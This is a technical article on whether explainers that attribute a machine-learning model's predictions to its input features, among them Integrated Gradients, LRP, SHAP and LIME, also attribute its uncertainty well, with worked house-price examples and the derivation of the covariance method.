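# Does a good explainer of predictions also explain uncertainty well?

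## What are the two kinds of attribution, and why compare their quality?

A feature attribution scores each input feature of a machine-learning model by how much it contributed to one prediction. An uncertainty attribution scores each feature by how much it contributed to the model's uncertainty about that prediction. Explainable AI research has focused mostly on predictions, and over the past decade it has produced dozens of scoring methods, called explainers. Work on uncertainty started later and mostly reuses those explainers. An explainer with a good record on predictions may not do well on uncertainty, though it is natural to assume it will.

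### One house, explained twice

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house from its floor area and location. Its average prediction is $300,000, but it predicts $420,000 for an unusually large house in a good district. A feature attribution divides the extra $120,000 between the two features, perhaps as $75,000 for floor area and $45,000 for location. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind explainers, treats the attribution as a vector with one signed entry per feature. Most of the methods it covers are designed to produce entries that add up to the gap between the prediction and a reference value, as the two amounts do here. This property is called conservation, or completeness in many papers.

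Now suppose that five copies of the model, trained on the same sales but from different random starting weights, price the house at $390,000, $405,000, $420,000, $435,000 and $450,000. The average is still $420,000, but the variance is 450 (in thousands of dollars, squared), a standard deviation of about $21,000. An uncertainty attribution divides this variance among the features. Floor area might receive 400 because the training data contain few houses this large and the copies extrapolate differently. Location might receive only 50 because the data contain many sales in the district, so the copies give similar estimates of its effect on the price.

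Most applied work explains the prediction but reports the uncertainty only as a number. *Predicting Residential Rents in Dakar Using Machine Learning* (2026) is typical. It breaks a listing's predicted rent into contributions from features such as location, surface area and number of bedrooms. It also gives a prediction interval meant to cover 80% of rents, with a median width of 376,376 CFA francs. It does not divide that width among the features, so a landlord cannot tell why a listing's interval is wide.

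A medical example shows what explaining uncertainty could add. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung-cancer screening model that wrongly returned a positive result for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The overall uncertainty was 0.916, and the paper's method attributed 0.48 of it to a yes-or-no feature, "Smoker". An oncologist who read the scores concluded that the feature was too coarse and the model needed to know how much the man smoked.

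### Where the uncertainty figure comes from

More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge, but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data themselves. Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *ConformaDecompose*, illustrate the difference with sales forecasts. Demand for a long-established product fluctuates from day to day however long its sales record, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A forecast for a new product has epistemic uncertainty because the product has hardly any sales record. They add that the boundary depends on context, since better inputs or a better model can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. Likewise, in the smoking example, differences in risk among people who all answer "yes" look like chance until somebody records the number of cigarettes.

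Before anyone can explain uncertainty, an uncertainty estimator has to put a figure on it. A deep ensemble is the method of the five house-price copies: train several networks separately and measure how far their predictions spread. With $M$ networks, predictions $y_m$ and average prediction $\bar{y}$, the figure is

$$s^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y_m-\bar{y})^2 .$$

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) used ten networks in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, but Monte Carlo dropout needs only one. It switches off randomly chosen neurons at prediction time, repeats this with new random selections, and takes the variance of the results. Monte Carlo dropconnect does the same with the network's weights instead of its neurons. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*.

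A network with a variance output takes a different route. It has two output neurons, one for the expected price $\hat{\mu}$ and one for the variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$ of actual prices around it. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, train such a network by minimising, over all examples, the sum of

$$\log\hat{\sigma}^2+\frac{(y-\hat{\mu})^2}{\hat{\sigma}^2},$$

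where $y$ is the true value. The fraction penalises a small variance wherever the errors are large, and the logarithm penalises a large variance everywhere, so the best the network can do is to match its variance to the typical squared error for inputs of that kind. They read the result as aleatoric uncertainty. The three estimators based on disagreement among models respond mainly to epistemic uncertainty.

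The correct attribution for the same house can change with the choice of estimator. If prices in the good district vary widely from sale to sale for reasons that no feature records, a variance output may be large because of location, while the ensemble's disagreement still comes from floor area.

### Five explainers

Gradient × Input requires the least computation of the explainers that recur in this literature. It multiplies each feature's value $x_i$ by the slope of the model's output $f$ with respect to that feature, giving the score $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, but the scores satisfy conservation only for linear models.

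Integrated Gradients repairs this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a reference input $b$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 g_i\bigl(b+t\,(x-b)\bigr)\,dt .$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores add up exactly to $f(x)-f(b)$, and they depend on the baseline. For the model $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of one half, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. Both results are correct because they compare the input with different baselines.

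Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It assigns the whole prediction to the output neuron as "relevance", then distributes each neuron's relevance to the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. In the basic rule, neuron $i$, with activation $x_i$ and connecting weight $w_{ij}$, receives the fraction $x_iw_{ij}/\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}$ of neuron $j$'s relevance. LRP is designed to conserve total relevance from layer to layer.

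SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. The $d$ features, which form the set $N$, are the players, and $v(S)$ is the prediction, counted from the average, when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the features already known, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before it in a random order. Suppose that floor area alone raises the predicted price by $60,000, location alone by $30,000, and the two together by $120,000, because space is worth more in a good district. Floor area adds $60,000 if it comes first and $90,000 if it comes second, an average of $75,000. Location adds $30,000 if it comes first and $60,000 if it comes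 second, an average of $45,000. These averages are the scores given earlier. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so SHAP software often estimates the scores from a sample of feature sets. The formula also doesn't define what it means for a feature to be unknown, and different conventions give different scores when features are correlated.

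LIME generates many slightly altered versions of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of this linear model are the attribution. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same house can give different scores.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

One way to compare the two lists for a house is to check how similar they are, and researchers disagree about what to expect. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that features important to the prediction contribute more to its uncertainty, so their method weights each feature's uncertainty score by its importance. Brown and Talbert (2022), as discussed by Schiller and colleagues, assumed that uncertain features should count against the prediction. Schiller and colleagues object that an outlying feature, such as a very large floor area, can both drive the predicted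 price and make it uncertain. Iversen and colleagues expect that in some settings the variables that affect the mean differ considerably from those that affect the variance. In their synthetic data, 70 features determine the mean and five others determine the noise.

How similar the two lists are depends on the model and the data, and does not show whether either list is right. On that synthetic dataset, a perfect explainer would return two lists with almost nothing in common, so an explainer that returned the same list twice would get at least one of them wrong.

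Another line of research measures how uncertain an explanation itself is. If the $75,000 attributed to floor area has a margin of $10,000 either way, that margin is the uncertainty in the attribution, not in the predicted price. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) samples many versions of a model, computes an attribution for each, and summarises the distribution by its mean, dispersion and quantiles. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) changes how LIME samples its altered inputs and reports 11.42% less uncertainty in the scores of the important features. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes in this group the Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, which put an interval around each score, and separates them from methods that explain the uncertainty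 of the prediction.

The two kinds of attribution are easy to confuse for a mathematical reason as well as a verbal one. The covariance method of Bley and colleagues computes uncertainty attributions from how explanations vary across an ensemble. Schiller and colleagues point out that this variation explains the spread of the ensemble's predictions only if the explainer meets certain conditions.

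Transfer is the claim that explainers which do better on predictions also do better on uncertainty. "Better" usually refers to faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what drives the explained quantity in the model. Because the claim is about how explainers rank, transfer could hold even if every explainer did worse on uncertainty than on predictions. It could also fail among explainers that all do tolerably well on both, if the best on one task were the weakest on the other.

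### What depends on the answer

Much has been written about explaining predictions. The survey by Sarpong and Commey draws on 56 papers that introduce methods and 20 that evaluate them. The choice of method matters because explainers often contradict each other. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much less has been written about explaining uncertainty, and Schiller and colleagues complain that the studies use such different tests that their results are hard to compare.

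If explainers that work well on predictions also work well on uncertainty, a hospital that wants to know why its screening model is uncertain can choose the explainer with the best record on predictions and expect it to be among the best available. Otherwise, the hospital can't rely on that record, and uncertainty explainers need their own tests, possibly separate ones for each uncertainty estimator.

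A poor choice could lead to bad decisions, since people would act on the scores. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, suggest using them to direct data collection and model design. For example, a property firm that sees floor area ranked highest might buy more records of large-house sales, but these would do little to reduce the uncertainty if the real cause were erratic pricing in the district. Iversen and colleagues mention that an uncertainty attribution could also reveal that a model is less certain for people of particular ages, even where the training data are balanced by age. An explanation of the predictions alone would miss this.

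Schiller and colleagues posed the question of transfer in this form. In March 2026 they graded the uncertainty attributions of five explainers on a wine-quality dataset and of four on images of handwritten digits, but they did not grade the same explainers on predictions. They name the relationship between the two kinds of quality as a subject for future research. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no later study that scored the same explainers on both tasks and correlated the results, although one may exist outside the places searched. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it is mathematical and concerns which properties of an explainer still hold when it explains uncertainty instead of predictions. The rest comes mostly from experiments that graded explainers on only one task.

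## How is an explainer of predictions made to explain uncertainty?

An explainer can divide outputs other than a predicted price among the input features. In direct application, it is given the uncertainty figure in place of a prediction. The covariance method of Bley and colleagues instead applies the explainer to each network's prediction in an ensemble and compares the explanations.

### Explaining a variance output

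In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen and colleagues add the variance neuron to an ordinary regression network. The neuron needs only one extra column of randomly initialized weights in the last layer, so anyone with a trained price model can add it without rebuilding the model.

Training has two stages because the loss given earlier can be unstable in large networks. A network whose price estimates are still poor can lower that loss by predicting a large variance, but improving the estimates then lowers the loss by less. Iversen and colleagues therefore train the mean on squared error alone before switching to the full loss.

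They then run Integrated Gradients, LRP or KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model) unchanged on the variance neuron, an approach they call variance feature attribution. Integrated Gradients still conserves, but its scores now add up to $\hat\sigma^2(x)-\hat\sigma^2(b)$. These scores show why the predicted price variance is higher for this house than for the baseline house. If the predicted variance is the same for both houses, the scores add up to zero, however large that variance is.

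The Gaussian distribution suits this approach because its variance is separate from its mean. In a Poisson distribution the two are equal, so an explanation of the variance would only repeat the explanation of the prediction. Yes-or-no classifiers have no variance neuron, so the paper suggests explaining the entropy of the predicted probability, or working with the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

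### Explaining entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fair coin, which has an entropy of 0.693 in natural units, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, which has an entropy of about 0.06. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* replaces the prediction with entropy in the value function, $v(S)$, and leaves the rest of the Shapley formula unchanged.

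Watson and colleagues, who wrote that paper, define two such value functions:

$$v_H(S)=H(Y\mid x_S),\qquad v_{H^*}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The function $v_H$ is the entropy of the outcome $Y$ given only the features in $S$. The function $v_{H^*}$ is the entropy of $Y$ given all the features, averaged over the possible values of those outside $S$. With $v_H$, the scores add up to the difference between the uncertainty when all the features are known and when none are, while with $v_{H^*}$ they add up to the difference between the uncertainty of this case and the average uncertainty across cases.

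In an example from the paper, $X$ and $Z$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $Y$ is normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. Ordinary SHAP gives $X$ all the credit for the prediction and $Z$ none. Under $v_{H^*}$, $X$ scores zero and $Z$ scores $\log z+1$, because the entropy of $Y$ given both features is $\log Z$ plus a constant. The score for $Z$ is −1.30 at $z=0.1$ and +0.89 at $z=0.9$. Under $v_H$, however, $X$ scores below zero for every input, because learning $X$ makes $Y$ easier to predict. A feature that does not affect the noise can therefore have a large score under $v_H$.

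Watson and colleagues use $v_{H^*}$ in all their experiments. Koenen and colleagues explain that $v_H$ is intractable because it requires the distribution of the outcome given every subset of features, while $v_{H^*}$ requires only the distribution given the full set of features. In practice, $v_{H^*}$ is the ordinary SHAP value function with an uncertainty estimator $h(x)$ in place of the model, so using it is also direct application.

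The way uncertainty is estimated depends on the task. In regression, a second model learns to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors. In classification with an ensemble, Watson and colleagues measure total uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged probabilities and aleatoric uncertainty as the average of the members' own entropies. The difference is epistemic uncertainty. For example, if two classifiers give a patient probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total entropy is 0.693, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. If both gave 0.5, the total would be the same but all of it would be aleatoric. SHAP can explain any of these uncertainty estimates.

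Entropy also measures uncertainty on a different scale from variance. For a normal distribution, it is half the logarithm of the variance, plus a constant. Suppose the variance of a house's price starts at 100, floor area multiplies it by four, and location doubles it. The contributions of floor area and location to entropy then have a ratio of 2 to 1, while their contributions to variance are 450 and 250, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Two studies that use SHAP to explain aleatoric uncertainty can therefore report different proportions for the same model.

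When a model forecasts several hours at once, a feature may affect how strongly the temperature at noon depends on the temperature at 11 a.m. without affecting the uncertainty of either. Scoring each hour separately gives such a feature a score of zero. Koenen and colleagues therefore define additional value functions, one for the entropy of each hour given the hours before it and another for the joint entropy of the whole forecast. They prove that a feature's score for the joint entropy is the sum of its scores for the conditional entropies.

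### Explaining the width of a prediction interval

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put an interval around a prediction. The user holds back part of the data, measures how far the trained model's predictions miss on it, and takes, for example, the 90th percentile $q$ of those misses. The interval $\hat y\pm q$ then covers at least about 90% of new cases, provided they resemble the held-back data. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) uses the width of this interval as the value function in the Shapley formula.

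In the basic version, the width is $2q$ for every house, so every house gets the same attribution. That attribution can show which features matter to uncertainty overall, but not why one house is harder to price than another. An adaptive version multiplies $q$ by an estimate $\hat\sigma(x)$ of the local spread, so the width is $2q\,\hat\sigma(x)$. Another trains models to predict a lower and an upper quantile of the price, then widens the gap between them by $2q$. Il Idrissi and colleagues also explain each end of the interval separately, since someone assessing flood risk, for example, may care only about the upper bound on the water level.

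To handle unknown features, they train a new model for each subset of features, recompute the errors on held-back data and build a new interval. This takes $2^d$ models for $d$ features, or 65,536 models for 16 features. Sampling $m$ random orderings of the features reduces the number of models to at most $m\times d$. In their 16-feature test, sampling 1,000 orderings made the calculation about ten times faster.

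Retraining makes the width behave like $v_H$ rather than $v_{H^*}$. A model trained without location makes larger errors and needs a wider interval, so location gets credit for narrowing the interval even if prices are equally noisy everywhere. In the paper's synthetic test, five features set the mean and five others set the variance. The attributions of interval width fell between those of the mean and those of the variance. Retraining would explain this, although Il Idrissi and colleagues attribute such differences to the use of quantiles. The scores still add up to the width with all features minus the width with none, but removing a feature sometimes narrows the interval, so a feature's share can be negative or above 100%.

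### Explaining an ensemble's variance directly

The variance of an ensemble is a function of the predictions of its $M$ networks. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients can differentiate that function and SHAP can evaluate it, but LRP needs it written as a network. Bley and colleagues, who compared their own method with direct application, built this network by adding a top layer that computes $(y_m-\bar y)^2$ for each prediction $y_m$, with the mean $\bar y$ held constant, and averages the results.

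Under the basic LRP rule, network $m$ then receives relevance of $(y_m-\bar y)^2/M$ and distributes it in the same proportions as its own prediction. Bley and colleagues do not state that this can attribute variance to a feature on which the networks agree. Suppose that each of the five house-price copies attributes $300,000 to location and between $90,000 and $150,000 to floor area. The copies disagree only about floor area, but location makes up at least two-thirds of every prediction, so direct LRP gives it about 323 of the 450 units of variance. Bley and colleagues used a variant, LRP-γ, that favours positive contributions, which would change the proportions but not the reason for the error.

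### The covariance method

Bley and colleagues begin by rewriting the ensemble variance as a sum of products of predictions:

$$s^2=\sum_{m,m'}b_{m,m'}\,y_m\,y_{m'},\qquad b_{m,m'}=\frac{1}{M}\mathbf 1_{\{m=m'\}}-\frac{1}{M^2}.$$

For two networks this is $(y_1^2-2y_1y_2+y_2^2)/4$. Explaining the variance now means explaining each product and adding up the results with the same coefficients.

Products belong more naturally to pairs of features than to single ones. Take two linear networks, $y_1=5x_1+3x_2$ and $y_2=x_1+x_2$. Their product is $5x_1^2+8x_1x_2+3x_2^2$, and the middle term involves both features. Bley and colleagues therefore give the pair $(i,j)$ the score of feature $i$ in one network times the score of feature $j$ in the other. Let $R_{im}$ be the score of feature $i$ in network $m$, and $\bar R_i$ its average over the ensemble. When the products are combined, the sum simplifies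 to

$$R_{ij}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(R_{im}-\bar R_i)(R_{jm}-\bar R_j),$$

which is the covariance between the two features' scores across the ensemble. With LRP as the explainer the method is CovLRP, and with Gradient × Input it is CovGI.

At the input (1, 1), the two linear networks predict 8 and 2, so the variance is 9. Their explanations are (5, 3) and (1, 1). The first feature's scores have a variance of 4, the second's have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 2. The entries of the covariance matrix are therefore 4, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 9. They also match the terms of the variance as a function of the inputs, $4x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$, where the two 2s combine to give the coefficient of $x_1x_2$.

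For linear networks in general, the entry for features $i$ and $j$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,w_j)\,x_ix_j$, where $w_i$ is a network's weight on feature $i$. A feature contributes on its own only if its value is not zero and its weight varies across the networks. Bley and colleagues prove that for piecewise linear networks, which include ReLU networks, the CovGI matrix equals $\tfrac12\nabla^2s^2\odot xx^\top$, half the second derivatives of the variance, each multiplied by the corresponding two feature values. CovGI measures the curvature of the variance, whereas Gradient × Input applied directly to the variance measures its slope.

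A matrix with $d^2$ entries is hard to read, so Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce it to one score per feature. The diagonal summary keeps only the entries $R_{ii}$. The marginal summary adds half of each interaction to each of the two features involved, which amounts to summing a row of the matrix:

$$r_i^{\text{diag}}=R_{ii},\qquad r_i^{\text{marg}}=\sum_j R_{ij}.$$

For the house in the previous section, the matrix might have 380 for floor area and 30 for location on the diagonal, and 20 in both other positions. The marginal summary then gives 400 and 50, the scores quoted there. The diagonal summary gives 380 and 30, leaving 40 unassigned. Diagonal scores can also add up to more than the total. If copies that credit floor area more credit location less, the scores vary widely while the predictions barely change. For example, two diagonal entries of 500 and two interactions of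 −275 would still total 450. Unlike marginal scores, diagonal scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature reduces uncertainty.

The interactions are sometimes the most interesting part. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks to forecast German electricity prices for the next 24 hours and applied CovLRP to three days in February 2020, when storm Sabine produced very high wind power. Renewable production and dips in demand both contributed strongly to the uncertainty, but they also interacted strongly around midnight, which neither summary would have shown. The researchers suspected that the networks were reacting to demand minus renewable production, which was not itself an input, and found that uncertainty was high across the month whenever this difference was low.

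### What the method inherits from its explainer

If each network's scores add up to its prediction, the entries of the covariance matrix add up to $s^2$, because their sum is the variance of the summed scores, and the summed scores are the predictions. The marginal summary therefore also adds up to $s^2$. If an explainer gives a feature a score of zero in every network, that feature also gets a score of zero for uncertainty, both alone and in every pair.

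If a feature gets a zero score in the explanations of predictions, it also gets zero in the explanation of uncertainty, even when that is wrong. LRP-γ gives no relevance to a feature whose value is zero, but in standardised data zero means an average value, which may still cause uncertainty. For the electricity forecasts, Bley and colleagues replaced each input $x$ with the four inputs $1-x$, $1+x$, $2-x$ and $2+x$, so at least one is always non-zero.

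Integrated Gradients does not conserve the prediction itself, because its scores add up to $y_m(x)-y_m(b)$ rather than to $y_m(x)$. If the five copies disagree about the baseline house, the covariance method with Integrated Gradients divides up the variance of $y_m(x)-y_m(b)$ across the copies, which can be larger or smaller than $s^2$. The two variances are equal if every copy predicts the same price for the baseline. LRP-γ also fails to fully conserve the prediction in networks with bias terms, which absorb some of the relevance before it reaches the features.

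Bley and colleagues allow any explainer, but Schiller and colleagues require one that conserves the prediction and is linear in it. Linearity means that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The explanation of one network's deviation from the average prediction, $y_m-\bar y$, is therefore that network's explanation minus the average explanation. This difference is the quantity inside the covariance.

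Schiller and colleagues say that LRP and Integrated Gradients meet the conditions, but LIME and versions of SHAP based on random sampling do not. Exact Shapley values are linear, but a sampled estimate has an error that changes with every run. If each network gets a fresh sample, the diagonal entry for a feature becomes the variance of its true scores plus the variance of the sampling error. The feature then appears to cause uncertainty even if all the networks agree on it. Using the same sampled orderings and the same reference input for every network should restore linearity for SHAP. LIME would still not meet the conditions, because its coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

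The results on wine quality fit this account. Schiller and colleagues recomputed each uncertainty attribution with new random seeds and compared the feature rankings. Under Monte Carlo dropout, the rank correlation between runs was at least 0.96 for LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, but 0.128 for LIME and 0.005 for SHAP. SHAP also spread its scores almost evenly over the 11 features, with an entropy of 2.378 out of a maximum of 2.398. Sampling error of similar size in every feature would produce that even spread. These failures are weak evidence of how well SHAP or LIME would do in direct application, because direct application doesn't take a variance over their errors.

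### How the two constructions are related

For Gradient × Input, direct application and the covariance method are closer than they look. Bley and colleagues do not state the following identity; it is derived here from their definitions. Differentiating the variance and multiplying by the feature's value gives

$$x_i\frac{\partial s^2}{\partial x_i}=\frac{2}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y_m-\bar y)\,x_i\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_i}=2\,\mathrm{Cov}_m(R_{im},\,y_m),$$

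since $x_i\,\partial y_m/\partial x_i$ is the Gradient × Input score $R_{im}$, and the deviations $y_m-\bar y$ sum to zero. The marginal summary of CovGI is $\mathrm{Cov}_m(R_{im},\sum_jR_{jm})$. When Gradient × Input conserves, $\sum_jR_{jm}=y_m$, so

$$x_i\frac{\partial s^2}{\partial x_i}=2\,r_i^{\text{marg}}.$$

Direct application therefore gives exactly twice the marginal summary of CovGI. The features rank the same, but the direct scores add up to $2s^2$, which violates conservation.

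Gradient × Input conserves in ReLU networks without bias terms. In such networks, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero removes the factor of two. Along the line from zero to the input, the slope of the variance grows in proportion to the distance travelled, so its average is half its final value. Applied directly, Integrated Gradients then equals the marginal summary. For the two linear networks above, direct SHAP with unknown features set to zero gives the same scores again, because the Shapley formula splits the interaction equally. LRP gives different ones:

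| Method, for a variance of 9 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CovGI, diagonal | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| CovGI, marginal | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients, direct | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| SHAP, direct | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Gradient × Input, direct | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| LRP (basic rule), direct | 5.06 | 3.94 | 9 |

The LRP result depends on how the top layer is built. If $-\bar y$ were a bias term in each top neuron instead of part of its activation function, the basic rule would give feature $i$ a score of $\frac1M\sum_m(y_m-\bar y)R_{im}$. This score equals the marginal summary of CovLRP whenever LRP conserves relevance.

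Most real networks have bias terms, so the identity holds only approximately. If $c_m$ is the part of network $m$'s prediction that its scores leave out, the direct score exceeds twice the marginal score by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}_m(R_{im},c_m)$. The gap seems modest in practice. In Bley and colleagues' feature-flipping tests, direct Gradient × Input and marginal CovGI averaged 0.338 and 0.343 on deep ensembles, and 0.432 and 0.434 on dropout. CovGI's distinguishing feature is its diagonal summary, which leaves out the interactions. Where this summary ranks features better than direct Gradient × Input, most of the improvement must come from that omission, since the covariance with the interactions included gives nearly the same ranking as direct application.

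## Why might an explainer be good at one task and bad at the other?

Better explanations of predictions may not give better explanations of uncertainty, even though the covariance method builds the latter from the former. A small example, invented for illustration, shows why.

### Two models and two faulty explainers

Take an ensemble of two linear models with features $a$ and $b$:

$$y_1=3a+b,\qquad y_2=3a-b.$$

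At $a=b=1$ the models predict 4 and 2, so the average prediction is 3 and the variance is 1. Both models add 3 for $a$, but $b$ raises one prediction by 1 and lowers the other by 1. For any inputs the average prediction is $3a$ and the variance is $b^2$, so the average depends only on $a$ and the variance only on $b$. The correct attributions at $a=b=1$ are therefore (3, 0) for the prediction and (0, 1) for the uncertainty.

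The standard explainers explain such models correctly. Bley and colleagues note that for linear models, LRP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and Shapley values all reduce to weight times feature value when the reference point is zero. That gives (3, 1) for $y_1$ and (3, −1) for $y_2$.

An explainer can make mistakes even when its scores add up to each prediction. For example, a "steady" explainer might move 2 units of credit from $a$ to $b$ in both models. An "erratic" explainer might move 2 units from $b$ to $a$ in $y_1$ and from $a$ to $b$ in $y_2$.

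| Explainer | Scores for $y_1$ | Scores for $y_2$ | Average | Variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Steady | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Erratic | (5, −1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (4, 1) |

The steady explainer attributes most of the average prediction to $b$, which has no effect on it, yet its uncertainty scores are perfect. The erratic explainer is perfect on the average prediction but assigns most of the uncertainty to $a$, even though the effect of $a$ is identical in every model. Its variances also add up to 5, while the ensemble's variance is only 1. The marginal summary, which includes the interaction between the features, gives 2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$. These scores add up to the correct total, but $a$ still ranks first.

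### What cancels in a covariance

The same thing happens in ensembles of any size. Let $T_{im}$ be the correct score of feature $i$ in model $m$, and let the explainer's score be $R_{im}=T_{im}+\bar E_i+e_{im}$. Here $\bar E_i$ is the explainer's average error on that feature across the ensemble, and $e_{im}$ is the amount by which its error on model $m$ differs from that average. Then

$$\bar R_i=\bar T_i+\bar E_i,$$

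$$\mathrm{Var}_m(R_{im})=\mathrm{Var}_m(T_{im})+2\,\mathrm{Cov}_m(T_{im},e_{im})+\mathrm{Var}_m(e_{im}).$$

Only the shared error $\bar E_i$ affects the explanation of the average prediction, and only the varying error $e_{im}$ affects the explanation of uncertainty. Shared error cancels out of the uncertainty explanation because a covariance depends only on deviations from the average. Varying error looks like disagreement among the models, so the method counts it as uncertainty. An explainer can have a lot of one error and little of the other, so it can be good at one task and bad at the other. If explainers with large shared errors also tended to have large varying errors, those good at one task would tend to be good at both, but only experiments can show whether this is the case.

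The two tasks are less separate if a study grades the explainer on each model's own prediction instead of the ensemble's average. The mean squared error for a feature is then $\bar E_i^2+\mathrm{Var}_m(e_{im})$, so if an explainer is accurate on every model, the part of its error that varies between models must be small. But that part can still be large compared with the disagreement between the models' predictions, even when it is small compared with the predictions themselves.

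Small errors in an explainer's scores can greatly distort their variance, as the five copies of the house-price model show. Suppose, as in the LRP example of the previous section, that the copies disagree only about floor area. The correct score for location is then $300,000 in every copy, and floor area accounts for the whole variance of 450. An explainer might instead give location $315,000, $285,000, $300,000, $285,000 and $315,000, from the lowest prediction to the highest. No score is more than 5% out, and the average is exactly right, but the scores have a variance of 180. Location therefore appears to contribute the equivalent of 40% of the total variance when it contributes nothing. If the copies' predictions were half as spread out, the total variance would be about 113, less than the 180 wrongly attributed to location.

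That could become a practical problem with large networks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes "epistemic collapse", in which epistemic uncertainty vanishes as networks grow. The explainer's varying error would then make up a growing share of the uncertainty scores, unless it shrank too.

The damage from varying error also depends on how the covariance matrix is summarised. When the scores add up to the prediction, a feature's marginal score equals $\mathrm{Cov}_m(R_{im},y_m)$, so an error matters only if it rises or falls with the predictions. In the house example, the errors are the same for the cheapest and most expensive copies. The marginal summary therefore gives location 0 and floor area 450, which is correct, while the diagonal summary gives them 180 and 630. The erratic explainer fails under both summaries because it scores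 $a$ too high where the prediction is high and too low where the prediction is low.

Schiller and colleagues used only the diagonal. Their poor results for SHAP may therefore say as much about that summary as about SHAP.

### Which faults are shared and which vary

Random sampling produces error that varies from model to model if each model gets its own sample. In the earlier house example, floor area adds $60,000 when it comes first in the ordering and $90,000 when it comes second. If 100 copies of the model agree exactly on these figures and SHAP samples one ordering for each copy, floor area scores $60,000 in about half the copies and $90,000 in the rest. The average will usually fall within a few thousand dollars of the correct $75,000, but the variance will be about 225 (in thousands of dollars squared), even though the copies agree. More copies would improve the average further but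 would not reduce the variance.

If every copy instead uses the same ordering, floor area scores either $60,000 in all of them or $90,000 in all of them. The variance is then zero, as it should be, but the average is wrong by $15,000. Sharing the ordering makes the error the same in every copy, which improves the explanation of uncertainty but worsens the explanation of the average prediction. Sampling more orderings per copy reduces both errors but takes more computation.

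Using the same samples for every network should also help when the networks disagree. Because shared samples make SHAP linear, the sampling error in the part of the prediction that all the networks share cancels. The remaining error is proportional to the disagreement rather than to the whole prediction. Statisticians use the same technique, called common random numbers, to compare simulated systems. It should also work for LIME if LIME fits its linear model by ordinary least squares to the same altered inputs for every network. These conclusions follow from the algebra, not from experiments.

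Deterministic explainers can also make varying errors. LRP's scores depend on a network's internal weights, and two networks can compute the same function with different weights. For positive inputs, one network might output $a$ directly and another compute $\max(0,a+b)-\max(0,b)$, which also equals $a$. At $a=b=1$, LRP-γ with γ = 0.2, the setting Bley and colleagues used, gives scores of (1, 0) for the direct network and about (0.86, 0.14) for the other. The variance of the predictions is zero, but the variance of each feature's score is about 0.005. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (1, 0) for both networks because it depends only on the function they compute.

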